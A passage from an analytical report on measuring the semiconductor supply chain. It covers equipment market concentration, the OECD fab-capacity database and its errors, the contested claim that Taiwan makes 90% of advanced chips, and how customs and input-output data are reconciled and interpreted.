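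Company rankings are weaker evidence. ECNS's *China narrows semiconductor equipment gap* (2026) cites a ranking by the Japanese research firm Global Net that placed NAURA fifth in the world by 2025 sales, behind ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron. Some of the ranking's figures were estimates, and NAURA's revenue was forecast at $6.7 billion to $7.5 billion. The American inspection-tool maker KLA is missing from this top five, although it had revenue of about $12 billion in its fiscal year 2025 and TechInsights' *WFE Market Share Summary* includes it in its own top five. Global Net probably leaves out some kinds of equipment that TechInsights counts.

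### How concentrated each market is

Lithography gets the darkest shade under the Explorer's 75% rule because the Netherlands alone has 79% of the market. Deposition gets the medium shade because two countries are needed to reach 75%: the United States and Japan, which together have 76%.

The HHI shows a similar pattern in more detail. For deposition, the four known shares give 61² + 15² + 11² + 7² = 4,116, and the missing 6% can add at most 36. The ranges below allow for missing shares in the same way.

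| Kind of tool, 2024 | Country-level HHI | Shade in the Explorer |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | 6,530–6,546 | Darkest |
| Deposition, all kinds | 4,116–4,152 | Medium |
| Physical vapour deposition | about 7,500 | Darkest |
| Chemical vapour deposition | 6,133–6,232 | Darkest |
| Dry etching | about 4,440 | Medium |
| Linear and discrete testing | 5,017–5,242 | Medium |

Deposition as a whole looks far less concentrated than two of its main branches because different countries lead in different branches. In the figures Lin used, Japan's Kokusai and Tokyo Electron had 84% of the market for tube-based tools, which treat many wafers at once in a furnace. A fab that loses its American vapour deposition tools cannot use a Japanese furnace instead, so shares in the narrow categories are more informative than shares of deposition as a whole.

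Even narrow categories can mislead if readers ignore market size. The 2021 report lists only one supplier, from the United States, for the laser systems that mark wafers with identifiers, which gives an HHI of 10,000. But the whole market was worth about $500,000, and Khan and colleagues thought other countries, including China, could readily develop the technology.

The 75% threshold also makes small changes look large. CSET's figures imply that the Netherlands had about 68% of lithography in 2019, which would have given it only the medium shade. The HHI was about 5,400 that year. But ASML was already the only company that made EUV scanners, so chipmakers at the most advanced nodes depended on it as completely then as in 2024.

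Country-level figures don't show how many companies a buyer can choose from. This matters little in lithography, where ASML's 79% share alone contributes 6,241 to the index, so the company-level HHI must lie between that and about 6,550. It matters much more in dry etching, where the leading suppliers are Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron and Hitachi in Japan. If each pair accounts for its country's whole share, the company-level HHI lies between about 2,200, with equal shares within each pair, and 4,400, with one dominant firm in each. The Chinese firms NAURA and AMEC, at about 5% each, add only 50 points to either figure, whereas China's 11% share adds 121 to the country-level index. The company shares in the 2025 release allow a closer calculation where they are complete.

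Which of two markets is more concentrated can depend on whether shares are counted by country or by company. In the older figures that Lin reports, two American companies had 84% of the tools that etch conductors and two Japanese companies had the other 16%. For tools that etch insulators, Tokyo Electron had 60% and Lam Research 36%. By country, the conductor tools are more concentrated, with an HHI of about 7,300 against 4,900. By company, they are probably less concentrated, because equal shares within each pair would give about 3,700, while the figure for the insulator tools would stay at 4,900. The company figure is more useful to a chipmaker worried that a supplier might fail or raise its prices, and the country figure to someone who wants to know how many governments could stop the sales.

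The gap between firm-level and country-level concentration may widen as China's share grows. In Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*, an official of the Chinese equipment makers' association counts dozens of domestic firms with similar products. The country-level HHI treats all of these firms as one supplier.

### What outsiders cannot check

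Most of the equipment figures in the open CSET dataset come from a closed source, TechInsights. Toolmakers report their revenue to TechInsights, which fills gaps with public information and its own modelling. CSET then adds up the results by country. Readers can reproduce only this last step. They can partly check total revenue against listed toolmakers' annual reports, but these seldom break it down as finely as the dataset does. The Observatory acknowledges that, for the 2021 figures, some commercial providers do not fully disclose their methods and that it could not vet them in detail.

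Copying figures by hand can also introduce errors. The 2021 report gives the 2019 market for dry stripping tools as $0.33 million, which is almost certainly a slip for $0.33 billion, since CSET puts the 2024 market at about $300 million. The error doesn't affect the shares, but anyone who used the market sizes as weights would have understated this market's size by a factor of a thousand. The current Explorer still uses figures from 2019 or 2022 for some inputs, so neighbouring entries may describe different years.

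The CSET figures omit tools that a conglomerate develops only for its own use. If a Chinese chipmaker's parent company built a working lithography machine for its own fabs, China's share would stay the same until the company sold one to someone else. The figures also don't show where each tool was sold. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA had combined revenue of $19 billion from China in fiscal 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, while direct shipments of tools from the United States to China fell to about $2 billion. Much of the difference came through the companies' factories in Singapore and Malaysia. The CSET dataset would count all of this as American revenue. For the same reason, the dataset cannot show whether a Chinese toolmaker won its share by competing with foreign firms or by selling to domestic fabs that had lost access to foreign machines.

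CSET calls market share a lagging indicator and warns against using it to judge what a particular company can build. For example, when Khan and colleagues wrote, TSMC was already using etching tools from the Chinese firm AMEC at its 7 nm and 5 nm nodes, though not for the finest features. Yet China had only 2.9% of the market for tools that etch insulators. Fabs take a long time to approve a new machine and order it in quantity only when they expand, so a working tool can take several years to gain a visible market share.

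## Factory data: where chips are physically made

Mapping where chips are made requires records of the fabs themselves, because CSET's equipment shares do not show which countries' fabs run the machines. The broadest free summary of such records comes from the OECD Semiconductor Production Database, which the OECD first analysed in *The chip landscape* in December 2025. The OECD does not seem to have published a later edition.

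### Counting wafers

The usual measure of a fab's capacity is wafer starts per month (WSPM), the largest number of wafers it can process in a month. The OECD notes that this measure does not account for the type of chip, the size of each chip or the share of chips that work.

Fabs use wafers of several diameters, mainly 6, 8 and 12 inches, so analysts convert wafer counts to a single size by area. Area grows with the square of the diameter, so one 12-inch wafer counts as (12/8)² = 2.25 8-inch wafers, and one 6-inch wafer as (6/8)², or about 0.56. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron plan several memory fabs that will each process 150,000 to 200,000 12-inch wafers a month. That equals 337,500 to 450,000 8-inch wafers, though the OECD rounds the lower figure to 330,000.

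Other analysts convert to 12-inch wafers instead. *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), a report by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the SIA, puts American capacity in 2022 at 1.12 million WSPM in 12-inch equivalents, or about 2.5 million in the OECD's unit. Comparing the two sources without converting would understate American capacity by more than half.

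The same WSPM can also require very different investments. Varadarajan and colleagues expect nearly 70% of spending on new fabs between 2024 and 2032 to go to nodes below 10 nm, because fabs for these nodes cost much more to build. They warn that a country that invests mostly in them will gain relatively little WSPM for its money.

### What the OECD database contains

The database has 1,433 fabs, of which 1,326 are in production, 53 under construction and 54 planned. "In production" includes fabs that are still running their first test wafers. "Planned" fabs may start construction next quarter or in more than five years. The total includes 145 research and pilot lines, but no plants that only package chips.

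Most of the information comes from commercial databases by SEMI and TechInsights. The SEMI database covers fabs of all wafer sizes, and the OECD used the third-quarter 2025 edition. TechInsights supplied a database of 12-inch fabs from September 2024 and a more general one from summer 2023. OECD staff then checked and corrected entries against company reports, interviews and news. The OECD describes the result as a snapshot of September 2025, but some of the information may date from summer 2023.

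China, Taiwan (which the OECD calls Chinese Taipei), South Korea, Japan and the United States together have 87% of the world's capacity in production. The European Union would rank sixth as a single country, with about 2 million wafer starts per month (WSPM). The ten largest companies have around half of world capacity. In Japan, 73 companies run fabs, but five of them have 58% of the country's capacity. Among the nine largest chipmaking economies, only China has less than half of its capacity in its top five companies.

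Counting fabs by location or by owner gives fairly similar results for the five largest economies, because domestic companies own most of the capacity in each. But foreign companies built most of the capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Austria and Ireland. Ownership data are also poor. STMicroelectronics is incorporated in the Netherlands, has its headquarters in Switzerland and runs fabs in Singapore, France and Italy, yet most commercial databases list it as either Swiss or Italian.

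### Capacity by type of chip

The OECD also sorts fabs by the kinds of chip they can make. It splits logic chips at 20 nm and separates memory chips into "commodity" and "specialty" types. Commodity memory means DRAM (the working memory in HBM stacks) and NAND (which stores data without power). The table gives the three largest economies for each type in 2025 and the largest additions that companies have planned or started to build.

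| Type of chip | In production, million WSPM | Upcoming, million WSPM |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic (below 20 nm) | Taiwan 1.55, US 0.84, China 0.39 | US 0.62, Taiwan 0.47 |
| Mature logic (20 nm and above) | China 4.23, Taiwan 2.48, Japan 1.24 | China 0.81, Japan 0.18, Germany 0.09 |
| Commodity memory | South Korea 4.58, China 2.37, Japan 2.21 | South Korea 2.36, US 1.71, China 0.38 |
| Specialty memory | Taiwan 1.18, China 0.92, US 0.67 | US 0.07, Taiwan 0.06 |
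| Analog | China 3.64, Taiwan 2.09, US 1.90 | US 0.64, China 0.57, Germany 0.27 |
| Power and discrete | China 6.28, Taiwan 2.42, Japan 1.60 | China 0.48, Germany 0.32, Japan 0.19 |

The OECD paper gives no world totals by type, but its count of 48 advanced logic fabs, with an average capacity of 72,000 WSPM, implies a total of about 3.5 million WSPM for advanced logic. On that total, Taiwan has about 45% of capacity, the United States 24% and China 11%. The six economies with the largest expansion plans intend to add 1.6 million WSPM. If they complete all of it, Taiwan's share will fall to about 40%, the American share will rise to about 29%, and South Korea will overtake China for third place.

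The same calculation for mature logic uses 244 fabs that average 47,000 WSPM and gives China 37% of world capacity in 2025. Varadarajan and colleagues expected China to reach that share only in 2032, up from 33% in 2022. Their cut-off is 28 nm instead of 20 nm, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but China seems to be ahead of their forecast. The market research firm TrendForce expected faster growth, from 33% in 2024 to 45% in 2027.

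The "advanced logic" row is too broad for AI because it includes 14 nm and 16 nm fabs, while AI accelerators for data centres use 3 nm to 5 nm nodes. Some of the American capacity (0.84 million) and probably most of the Chinese capacity (0.39 million) could not make NVIDIA's current processors. The memory row is also too broad because it combines DRAM with NAND and does not separate HBM from other DRAM.

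### Errors in the fab records

The commercial databases disagree about what individual companies can make. The OECD compared three lists of process nodes for Samsung's foundry business:

| Source | Nodes listed (nm) |
|---|---|
| Samsung's website | 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 14, 28, 70, 90, 130, 180 |
| SEMI | 3, 8, 9, 11, 28 |
| TechInsights | 3, 5, 10, 14, 20, 28, 40, 65 |

Only 3 nm and 28 nm appear on all three lists. Neither database lists 4 nm, one of the nodes that AI accelerators use. The data on GlobalFoundries, whose own list runs from 12 nm to 130 nm, has similar gaps. SEMI leaves out three of the company's nodes and adds two, one of them 9 nm. In a table of capacity below 10 nm, the 9 nm entry could make GlobalFoundries look like a maker of the most advanced chips.

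The two providers also record nodes differently. SEMI gives each fab a single node, often the smallest it can make, whereas TechInsights gives a range with rough shares. The same fab may appear as 40 nm in SEMI's database and as 40, 65, 90 and 130 nm in TechInsights'. SEMI's method therefore tends to lead to overestimates of capacity at the smallest nodes. Grouping nodes into ranges reduces this error, but the grouped data cannot be used to estimate capacity for, say, 28 nm logic alone.

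Counting capacity by chip type causes a different error, double counting. Neither provider records how a fab divides its wafers among products, so the OECD counts a fab's full capacity under every type it can make. A fab with 40,000 WSPM that makes both analog chips and specialty memory adds 40,000 to each row. The 810 fabs have 1,263 entries across the six types, so the average fab appears about one and a half times. Adding up a country's rows can therefore overstate its capacity.

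This double counting hardly affects the two rows that matter most for AI. 96% of advanced logic fabs and more than 88% of commodity memory fabs make only that type of chip, compared with about 25% of mature logic fabs. China's 4.23 million WSPM in the mature logic row is what its fabs could produce if they made nothing else, so its actual mature logic output must be lower.

Another 375 fabs, almost a third of all those in production (excluding research and pilot lines), are missing from the rows because the OECD has no chip type for them. Leaving them out lowers the totals while double counting raises them, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out for any particular country.

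The OECD's figures probably understate Chinese capacity. Chinese companies have little reason to publish details while other governments complain of excess capacity in older chips, and data providers have sometimes updated their records on Chinese fabs only after the press reported new investments. The figure of 0.39 million WSPM is therefore closer to a minimum than a best guess when estimating how many advanced chips China could make.

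Plans for new fabs are the least reliable part of the data. The lighting and sensor company ams-OSRAM started building a fab in Kulim, Malaysia, in 2022, and a 2023 database update rated it as highly likely to open. The company scaled the project back in 2024, and the database now lists the fab as not expected to open in the near future. The OECD reports similar reversals for Intel's fab in Magdeburg, Germany, and Samsung fabs in Pyeongtaek, South Korea. Varadarajan and colleagues had forecast that Europe and Japan would have about 12% of logic capacity below 10 nm by 2032, helped by investments including Magdeburg. That forecast now looks too high.

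The OECD gives no margins of error for these numbers because, it says, much of the data consists of the providers' own educated guesses, to which statistical confidence intervals do not apply.

### Why two fabs at the same node may not be interchangeable

Fabs tune each node for particular products. Some 40 nm lines use BCD (bipolar-CMOS-DMOS), which combines control circuits and power switches on one chip, while others are optimised for radio chips. A company that designs a power management chip for a 40 nm BCD line and then loses its supplier can make little use of a 40 nm radio line. Tower Semiconductor, a foundry, offers six different technologies at 65 nm and seven at 180 nm. The OECD finds that neither SEMI nor TechInsights consistently records these differences, so their databases can't be used to work out which fabs could replace one another.

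A suitable fab may also be closed to outside customers, because an integrated manufacturer's fab normally serves only its owner. The OECD checked the business models of the 50 largest chipmakers, which have 82% of world capacity. By this count, China and Taiwan are the only economies where foundries have more than half of the capacity. In the United States, integrated manufacturers would still have more than half after the planned expansions. In an emergency, NVIDIA and other fabless companies could therefore use much less than the country's total capacity.

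Packaging can also tie a design to one supplier. An AI chip that depends on both a foundry's process node and its advanced packaging is hard to move to another foundry, even one with spare wafer capacity. The OECD therefore considers wafer capacity alone increasingly inadequate for comparisons.

A fab that can make several types of chip, such as analog, power and mature logic, can change its mix somewhat as demand changes. This makes shortages and excess capacity in older chips harder to predict.

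### The claim that Taiwan makes 90% of the most advanced chips

Many articles say that Taiwan makes over 90% of the world's most advanced chips. In the OECD figures above, its share of advanced logic is about 45%. Both numbers come largely from SEMI's records of fabs.

The 90% figure comes from a report by BCG and SIA (2021). According to SEMI's fab database, Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10 nm in 2019, and South Korea had the other 8%. BCG's *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain* gives the same figures, also as shares of capacity. At the time, logic chips below 10 nm accounted for only about 2% of the world's chipmaking capacity.

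The original figure was for capacity at fabs in Taiwan, but in June 2021 a White House review said that the world economy depended on "Taiwanese firms for 92 percent of leading-edge semiconductor production", as quoted in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *US jobs rely on Taiwan's security* (2021). By 2026, the claim was often about a single company. Klingler-Vidra (2026), in *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry*, writes that TSMC produces more than 90% of the most advanced chips. DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026) attributes the 90% to Taiwan in its introduction and to TSMC in its text, although TSMC also has a fab in Arizona. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* stays closer to the original and says that about 90% of the most advanced logic chips are physically made in Taiwan.

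BCG and the SIA themselves have since published a much lower figure. For 2022, Varadarajan and colleagues give Taiwan 69% of capacity below 10 nm and South Korea 31%. Part of the drop may come from a change of method, since they exclude research fabs and fabs with a capacity of less than 5,000 wafer starts per month. But the category was so small in 2019 that a few new production lines in South Korea could also have changed the shares a great deal. In February 2025, the American think tank ITIF (2025) still gave Taiwan 92% of capacity for the most complex logic chips, and compared it with a US share of 0% from 2022.

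Taiwan's share depends heavily on the cut-off for "advanced". I-Connect007's *China, US Bolster Semiconductor Independence* reports two shares from TrendForce with different cut-offs, and CSET's *Sustaining U.S. Competitiveness in Semiconductor Manufacturing* has an older estimate for 5 nm alone.

| Source | Year | Capacity counted | Taiwan's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCG and SIA | 2019 | Logic below 10 nm | 92% |
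| CSET | not stated | Logic at 5 nm | about 85% |
| I-Connect007 | 2023 | 7 nm and below | nearly 80% |
| Varadarajan and colleagues | 2022 | Logic below 10 nm | 69% |
| I-Connect007 | 2023 | 16/14 nm and below | 68% |
| OECD | 2025 | Logic below 20 nm | about 45% |

The 2021 report has enough detail to test whether the cut-off explains the OECD's low figure. Capacity below 10 nm was 2% of the world total, and Taiwan had 92% of it. Logic capacity between 10 nm and 22 nm was another 8%, of which Taiwan had 28% and the United States 43%. Taiwan's share of the two groups combined was therefore (0.92 × 2 + 0.28 × 8) / 10, or about 41% (38% to 44%, allowing for rounding in the inputs). Since Taiwan's share was already below half in 2019 with a cut-off close to the OECD's, the OECD's 45% is not evidence that its share has fallen.

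TrendForce's 68% is much higher than the OECD's 45%, even though the cut-offs are similar. The likely reason is that TrendForce counts only foundries, while the OECD also counts fabs where companies such as Intel make their own processors. This would also explain why the United States has 12% in TrendForce's figures but about 24% in the OECD's.

These figures are all shares of capacity, and Taiwan's share of output could be higher. If Samsung's most advanced lines stand idle more often than TSMC's, or if more of their chips are defective, they produce less than their WSPM suggests. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC rides AI wave to net nearly 70% of global foundry market* (2026) reports that TSMC had 69.9% of foundry revenue in 2025, but that figure includes older nodes and fabs abroad, so it doesn't establish Taiwan's share of advanced output. Taiwan may well make over 90% of chips at 3 nm, or of AI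 processors, but a capacity figure from 2019 can't show this, and the OECD database does not record output. The 69% for 2022 is safer to quote because its date, unit and cut-off are clear.

Claims about Taiwan's share of all chips vary even more. ITIF says that Taiwan produces 18% of the world's semiconductors, while DW puts the share at nearly two-thirds of global output in 2025. The 18% matches Taiwan's share of total fab capacity in 2022. DW's figure is too high for a share of all chips and is probably a share of foundry revenue.

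Forecasts of the American share have the same problem. Varadarajan and colleagues expect the United States to have nearly 30% of logic capacity below 10 nm by 2032, while Taiwan's share falls to 47%, as TrendForce notes. TrendForce's own forecast for advanced nodes in 2030 is 28% for the United States and 55% for Taiwan, according to SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025). The OECD's list of upcoming fabs implies about 29% for the United States. These similar American shares imply very different amounts of construction, because they start from 0% in the first case, 24% in the OECD's and, if TrendForce has kept its 2023 definition, 12% in its forecast.

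Lien Hsien-ming, a Taiwanese economist, expects less than 15% of TSMC's most advanced production to be in the United States by 2029, according to IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC’s advanced chips to US expected* (2026). His forecast covers only TSMC, so it could be right even if the American share of world capacity reaches 28%, because Intel and Samsung are also expanding there.

### What is free and what is for sale

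SEMI and TechInsights sell the detailed records. SEMI's World Fab Watch covers more than 1,500 fabs and gives each one's location, capacity, technology and planned investment. SEMI and TechSearch International produce a separate database of packaging and test plants, and SEMI (2026) announced its latest edition in July.

Most of the free data are totals, such as the OECD's figures by country, node range and chip type. The BCG and SIA reports give percentages in charts, and TrendForce releases a few headline shares to the press. Company reports are also free, and OECD staff used them to correct the commercial data.

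Open lists of individual fabs also exist, but they have less detail. Varadarajan and colleagues published a map of plants worth over $100 million that companies had announced since 2020. It gives each plant's owner, town, status and investment size, but not its capacity. Wikipedia's list of fabs includes older plants, but it depends on what volunteers can find in announcements and the news.

An open list of advanced logic fabs and their capacities would be manageable to build, since the OECD counts only 48 and a few companies own most of them. A researcher could record the source and date of each capacity figure and leave a blank where a company publishes none. Covering the 475 fabs that can make power chips would take far longer, and for many of them the commercial databases may be the only source of capacity figures.

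## Customs data: what crosses borders

Customs records show where a country's chips go next and where its machines and chemicals come from, because traders declare the type, value and partner country of nearly every shipment. Fab records show how many wafers a country can process, but not these trade links. To turn customs declarations into market shares, analysts choose the product codes, download the trade flows, reconcile the exporter's and importer's reports, and divide each country's trade by the world total.

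### Choosing the codes

Customs offices classify goods by the Harmonized System (HS), in which longer codes are more specific. For example, code 8542 covers all integrated circuits, while 854232 covers only memory chips. Countries share the first six digits and add their own after that, so detailed Chinese and American codes may not match.

| HS code | What it covers | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
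| 8542 | Integrated circuits, including processors (854231) and memory (854232) | Puts AI processors together with cheap controllers |
| 8541 | Diodes, transistors and other discrete devices | Includes solar cells and LEDs |
| 8486 | Machines for making wafers and chips, and their parts | Includes machines for flat-panel displays; leaves out many inspection tools (903082 and 903141) |
| 3818 | Wafers for electronics | Includes wafers for solar cells |
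| 3707 | Photographic chemicals, such as photoresist | Includes printer toner |
| 8471 | Computers, including AI servers | Includes laptops |
| 8473 | Computer parts, including boards that carry AI chips | Includes parts for other office machines |

The last two codes matter for AI because a chip no longer falls under code 8542 once a manufacturer mounts it on a board or builds it into a server. Data for 8542 alone will therefore miss much of the trade in AI chips.

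Solar goods can badly distort trade data on the chip supply chain. Rabobank's *Mapping Global Supply Chains* (2023), which sorts traded goods into four production steps, finds that Japan and China were the largest net exporters of wafers in 2021. Japan's position fits what we know of its wafer makers, but China's is probably due to solar wafers, an industry it dominates. The study also finds that more than 70% of Germany's exports of high-purity silicon went to China, where much of it probably ended up in solar panels.

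The codes also change every few years, most recently in 2022. A comparison over time should therefore use one edition of the HS throughout, even if an older edition has less suitable categories.

### Reconciling two reports of the same shipment

Comtrade, the United Nations trade database, collects the figures that countries report each year. National customs offices often publish more detailed figures sooner. Comtrade may contain two values for the same trade flow, one reported by the exporter and one by the importer, and these rarely agree.

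The importing and exporting countries can report different values for the same trade, partly because importers usually include the cost of transport and insurance and exporters leave it out. The two countries may also use different product codes, or record a December shipment in different years. Customs officers tend to check where imports were made, because tariffs depend on it, but pay less attention to where exports finally go. Gaulier and Zignago (*BACI*, 2010) found that the two reports differed by more than 100% in over half of the six-digit flows they compared.

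Their paper describes BACI, a free dataset from the French research centre CEPII that gives a single value for each flow. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate the freight cost from the distance between the countries, whether they share a border or lack a coast, and the product's typical value per tonne, then subtract it from the importer's figure. The average estimate in the 2010 paper was about 3%.
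2. Rate each country's reliability by how far its reports tend to differ from its partners' reports, after allowing for the products it trades and the partners it has.
3. Average the two values, with more weight on the more reliable country.

If E is the exporter's value, M the importer's value without freight, and w the exporter's weight, the result is

V = w × E + (1 − w) × M.

Suppose Japan reports $100 million of exports and the buyer reports $130 million of imports. Removing freight costs of 3.3% lowers the buyer's figure to about $126 million. If Japan's figure gets a weight of 0.7 based on the country's reliability, BACI records 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 126, or about $108 million.

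CEPII still uses this approach, though its latest release simplifies the freight step, with little effect on the results (Cotterlaz 2026, *January 2026 BACI update*). But averaging only helps when both countries report a flow, which was the case for 35% of flows in the 2010 paper. The rest relied on one country's report.

Two matching reports are not always independent evidence either. Finnish Customs' *Impact of the change in the data collection method for imports* (2026) explains that Finland now compiles its imports from other EU countries entirely from those countries' export data. From 2026, Finland's import figures will match its EU partners' export figures much more closely, but only because both come from the same source.

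BACI also lags too far behind for current questions. CEPII releases it each January and warns that the newest year is often incomplete and may later change a lot. The January 2026 release runs to 2024, so anyone studying 2025 has to use Comtrade or national customs data and reconcile the reports on their own.

### Errors that reconciliation leaves in place

Comtrade lists Taiwan's trade under code 490, "Asia, not elsewhere specified", because the UN does not publish trade statistics under Taiwan's name. CEPII considers this code a reliable substitute, since hardly any other trade falls under it. A script that matches countries by their standard codes may drop 490 without warning. If Taiwan has 20% of exports in some category, leaving it out raises every other country's calculated share by a quarter.

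Hong Kong, by contrast, appears as a large chip exporter although it makes few chips, because traders there buy chips and ship them on. BACI leaves out re-exports that Hong Kong and the United States declare, because Gaulier and Zignago saw no way to find out where the goods finally went. The OECD's alternative dataset, BIMTS, uses an algorithm to identify re-exports and assign them to the country that produced the goods.

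Singapore is harder to correct for, because it has real fabs and tool factories as well as a large transit trade. Rabobank finds that Taiwan sent most of its processors to Singapore and South Korea in 2021. That could mean that companies in Singapore used the processors, tested them or simply forwarded them. (The same uncertainty helps smugglers of AI chips, who can route them through third countries.)

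Customs codes also group cheap and advanced goods together. Code 854231 covers both NVIDIA processors and the controllers in washing machines, and 854232 covers both HBM and the memory in cheap phones. Value per kilogram can help distinguish them because advanced chips are worth far more for their weight, but it is an average over everything in the trade flow. The UN also estimates some missing quantities, and Gaulier and Zignago warn that the method it has used since 2005 tends to make unit values look more alike than they are.

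Trade statistics count the full value of a chip each time it crosses a border. Suppose a Taiwanese fab sends dies worth $100 to Malaysia, where a packaging plant adds $10 of work and ships the finished chips to China. Recorded chip exports total $210, although the chips are worth $110. Malaysia has 52% of the recorded exports but added 9% of the value. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2022) reports that a chip supply chain crosses borders 70 times before the product reaches its user. That number must include crossings by inputs as well as chips, but even two or three crossings are enough to distort countries' export shares.

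Customs data omit some of the most important transactions. A chip designer can download American design software or license a British processor design without any goods crossing a border. Sales within a country are missing too, so a Chinese fab that supplies only Chinese phone makers adds nothing to China's chip exports.

### China's equipment imports in 2025

Customs figures for China's purchases of American chipmaking equipment differ widely from companies' own accounts. KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia amid supply chain shift*, a licensed copy of a Nikkei Asia article, reports an analysis of Chinese customs data. Direct imports from the United States fell by more than 34% in 2025 to about $2 billion, the lowest since 2017. Imports from Singapore rose by more than 17% to $5.7 billion, and those from Malaysia more than doubled to $3.4 billion.

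These growth rates imply that China imported roughly $9.6 billion of equipment from the three countries in 2024 and $11.1 billion in 2025. The US share fell from about a third to less than a fifth.

Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA reported nearly $19 billion of revenue from China in fiscal 2025, about $17 billion more than China's direct equipment imports from the United States. Part of this gap is equipment the three companies ship from their factories in Singapore and Malaysia.

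But these factories can account for little more than half of the gap. Even if the three companies had made every machine that China imported from Singapore and Malaysia, that would come to only $9.1 billion. The real figure must be lower, because Singapore also has toolmakers of its own, such as ASM Pacific. At least $8 billion of the companies' revenue therefore needs another explanation, and there are several candidates:

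- **Services.** The companies' revenue includes maintenance and upgrades, which may involve no imported machine.
- **Other factories.** Applied Materials also manufactures in Taiwan and KLA in China itself.
- **Product codes.** Many of KLA's inspection tools fall outside code 8486. KrASIA does not list the codes that Nikkei used.
- **Dates.** The fiscal years of Lam and KLA ended in June 2025, so about half of their revenue belongs to 2024. Applied Materials' year ended in October.
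- **Prices.** A company may declare the price that one of its subsidiaries charges another, which can be lower than what the Chinese customer pays.

Direct imports are a very poor measure of China's dependence on American toolmakers. Direct imports from the United States were about 4% of the $49.3 billion that SEMI reports for Chinese equipment purchases in 2025, while the three companies' revenue was equal to about 39%. The 39% is somewhat too high if SEMI leaves out services, but no plausible correction would bring it near 4%. The revenue figure counts sales by where a company has its headquarters, while the customs figure is closer to the share of equipment made in the United States.

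The gap is not evidence that anyone evaded export controls. Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, told Nikkei that American toolmakers were expanding in Southeast Asia mainly to serve customers outside the United States. Companies can do this legally, and the customs totals do not show which machines they sold or whether they had licences. Measuring how much production has moved would also require the same comparison for earlier years.

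It is also unclear what "from Singapore" means. Chinese import statistics normally record the country of origin, which would make these machines Singaporean products. But KrASIA describes the figures as "by shipment origin", which could also mean the place a machine was last shipped from. If so, some of the $5.7 billion could be American machines that passed through a Singapore warehouse.

A researcher could settle part of this with public records. Chinese customs publishes imports by month, country and detailed product code, and the researcher could reconstruct the companies' calendar-year revenue from their quarterly reports. The researcher would still need a better estimate of what the companies earn from services and from factories elsewhere.

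### The EconPol study: 72 products

*Complexities and Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (Hillrichs and Wölfl, 2025) covers the whole chain, using BACI data for 2022. It selects 72 six-digit products: 16 materials, 29 kinds of equipment and 27 "final chips". The study is often linked with a larger number of chip types because EconPol, the research network, says in its announcement, *Mutual Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain*, that export leadership varies across 75 of them. An industry survey distinguishes roughly that many types, but the trade data are much coarser, and even the 27 "final chips" include resistors and printed circuit boards.

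World trade in the 72 products totaled $1.2 trillion. China, Taiwan and South Korea together accounted for about half of chip exports (codes 8541 and 8542 only). South Korea led in memory, and Taiwan and China were the top two exporters of every other kind of integrated circuit. The United States, Germany and Japan were serious competitors in power chips, optical chips and sensors.

Hillrichs and Wölfl also calculated an HHI for each product, on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 10,000. Photographic plates were the most concentrated, at 0.4, because Japan had more than 60% of their exports. Resistors were the least concentrated, at 0.06.

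To see who depends on whom, they compared trade in both directions between each pair of countries:

net share = (exports − imports) / (exports + imports).

A value of 1 means all the trade goes one way, and 0 means it balances. South Korea, Taiwan and China all had deficits with the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, which sell them equipment. Hillrichs and Wölfl conclude that dependence is mutual and bargaining power is therefore shared. The data show mutual dependence, but trade balances alone are not enough to show that bargaining power is shared. A phone maker is affected by a loss of chips within weeks, whereas a fab cut off from new equipment can keep using the machines it has, at least while it can get spare parts.

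The $1.2 trillion is probably too high, because some of the equipment codes have little to do with chips. One of them, 842132, covers filters for the exhaust of combustion engines. Trade in car parts could therefore make countries such as Germany look more important to chipmaking than they are. The results for specific codes, such as memory chips or semiconductor machinery, are safer to use than the totals. (Infineon, a German chipmaker, helped to fund the research, though the data are public and anyone can repeat the calculations.)

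### Tracing value added through the chain

The OECD study *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain* (Haramboure, Lalanne and colleagues, 2023) uses input-output tables to deal with goods that cross several borders. These tables record how much each industry in each country buys from every other industry.

These tables capture indirect dependence. Suppose a car worth $100 contains $2 of chips that the carmaker buys directly and $20 of electronic parts, and that chips make up 10% of the value of those parts. The car then depends on $4 of chips, although the carmaker's own purchases show only $2. To do this for the whole economy, economists calculate

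X = (I − A)⁻¹ Y.

Y is what final buyers purchase, and X is the total output each industry must produce to supply it. Each entry in the table A gives the value of one industry's product that another industry needs to produce a dollar of output. I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The inverse equals I + A + A² + …, so it adds up the final goods, their inputs, the inputs to those inputs, and so on. Multiplying each industry's output by its value-added share then shows how much each country contributed.

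The main difficulty was that the standard tables put chips in the same industry as computers and phones. Haramboure and colleagues separated them in three steps:

1. They took detailed national tables for South Korea, Japan, Malaysia, Taiwan and the United States, which list chips separately.
2. They filled in the other countries from these five. China got Malaysia's figures, for example, and EU countries got the average of Japan and the United States.
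3. They adjusted the flows between countries until they matched recorded trade under codes 8541 and 8542.

In 1995, the United States and Japan produced more than half of the world's semiconductor value added, and China, South Korea and Taiwan produced about 20%. By 2018, these shares had almost exactly reversed. Chips accounted for about 8% of the final value of computers and other electronics, compared with 2% for coal, oil and gas.

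The results for China are the weakest because they use Malaysia's figures as a substitute, and Malaysia's chip industry mainly does assembly and testing, while China has many fabs. Haramboure and colleagues say that the five economies with detailed tables had 75% of the world's value added in 2018, but they give about the same share for the top five producers, which include China. The five with detailed tables must therefore have had less than 75%, unless Malaysia's chip industry was as large as China's.

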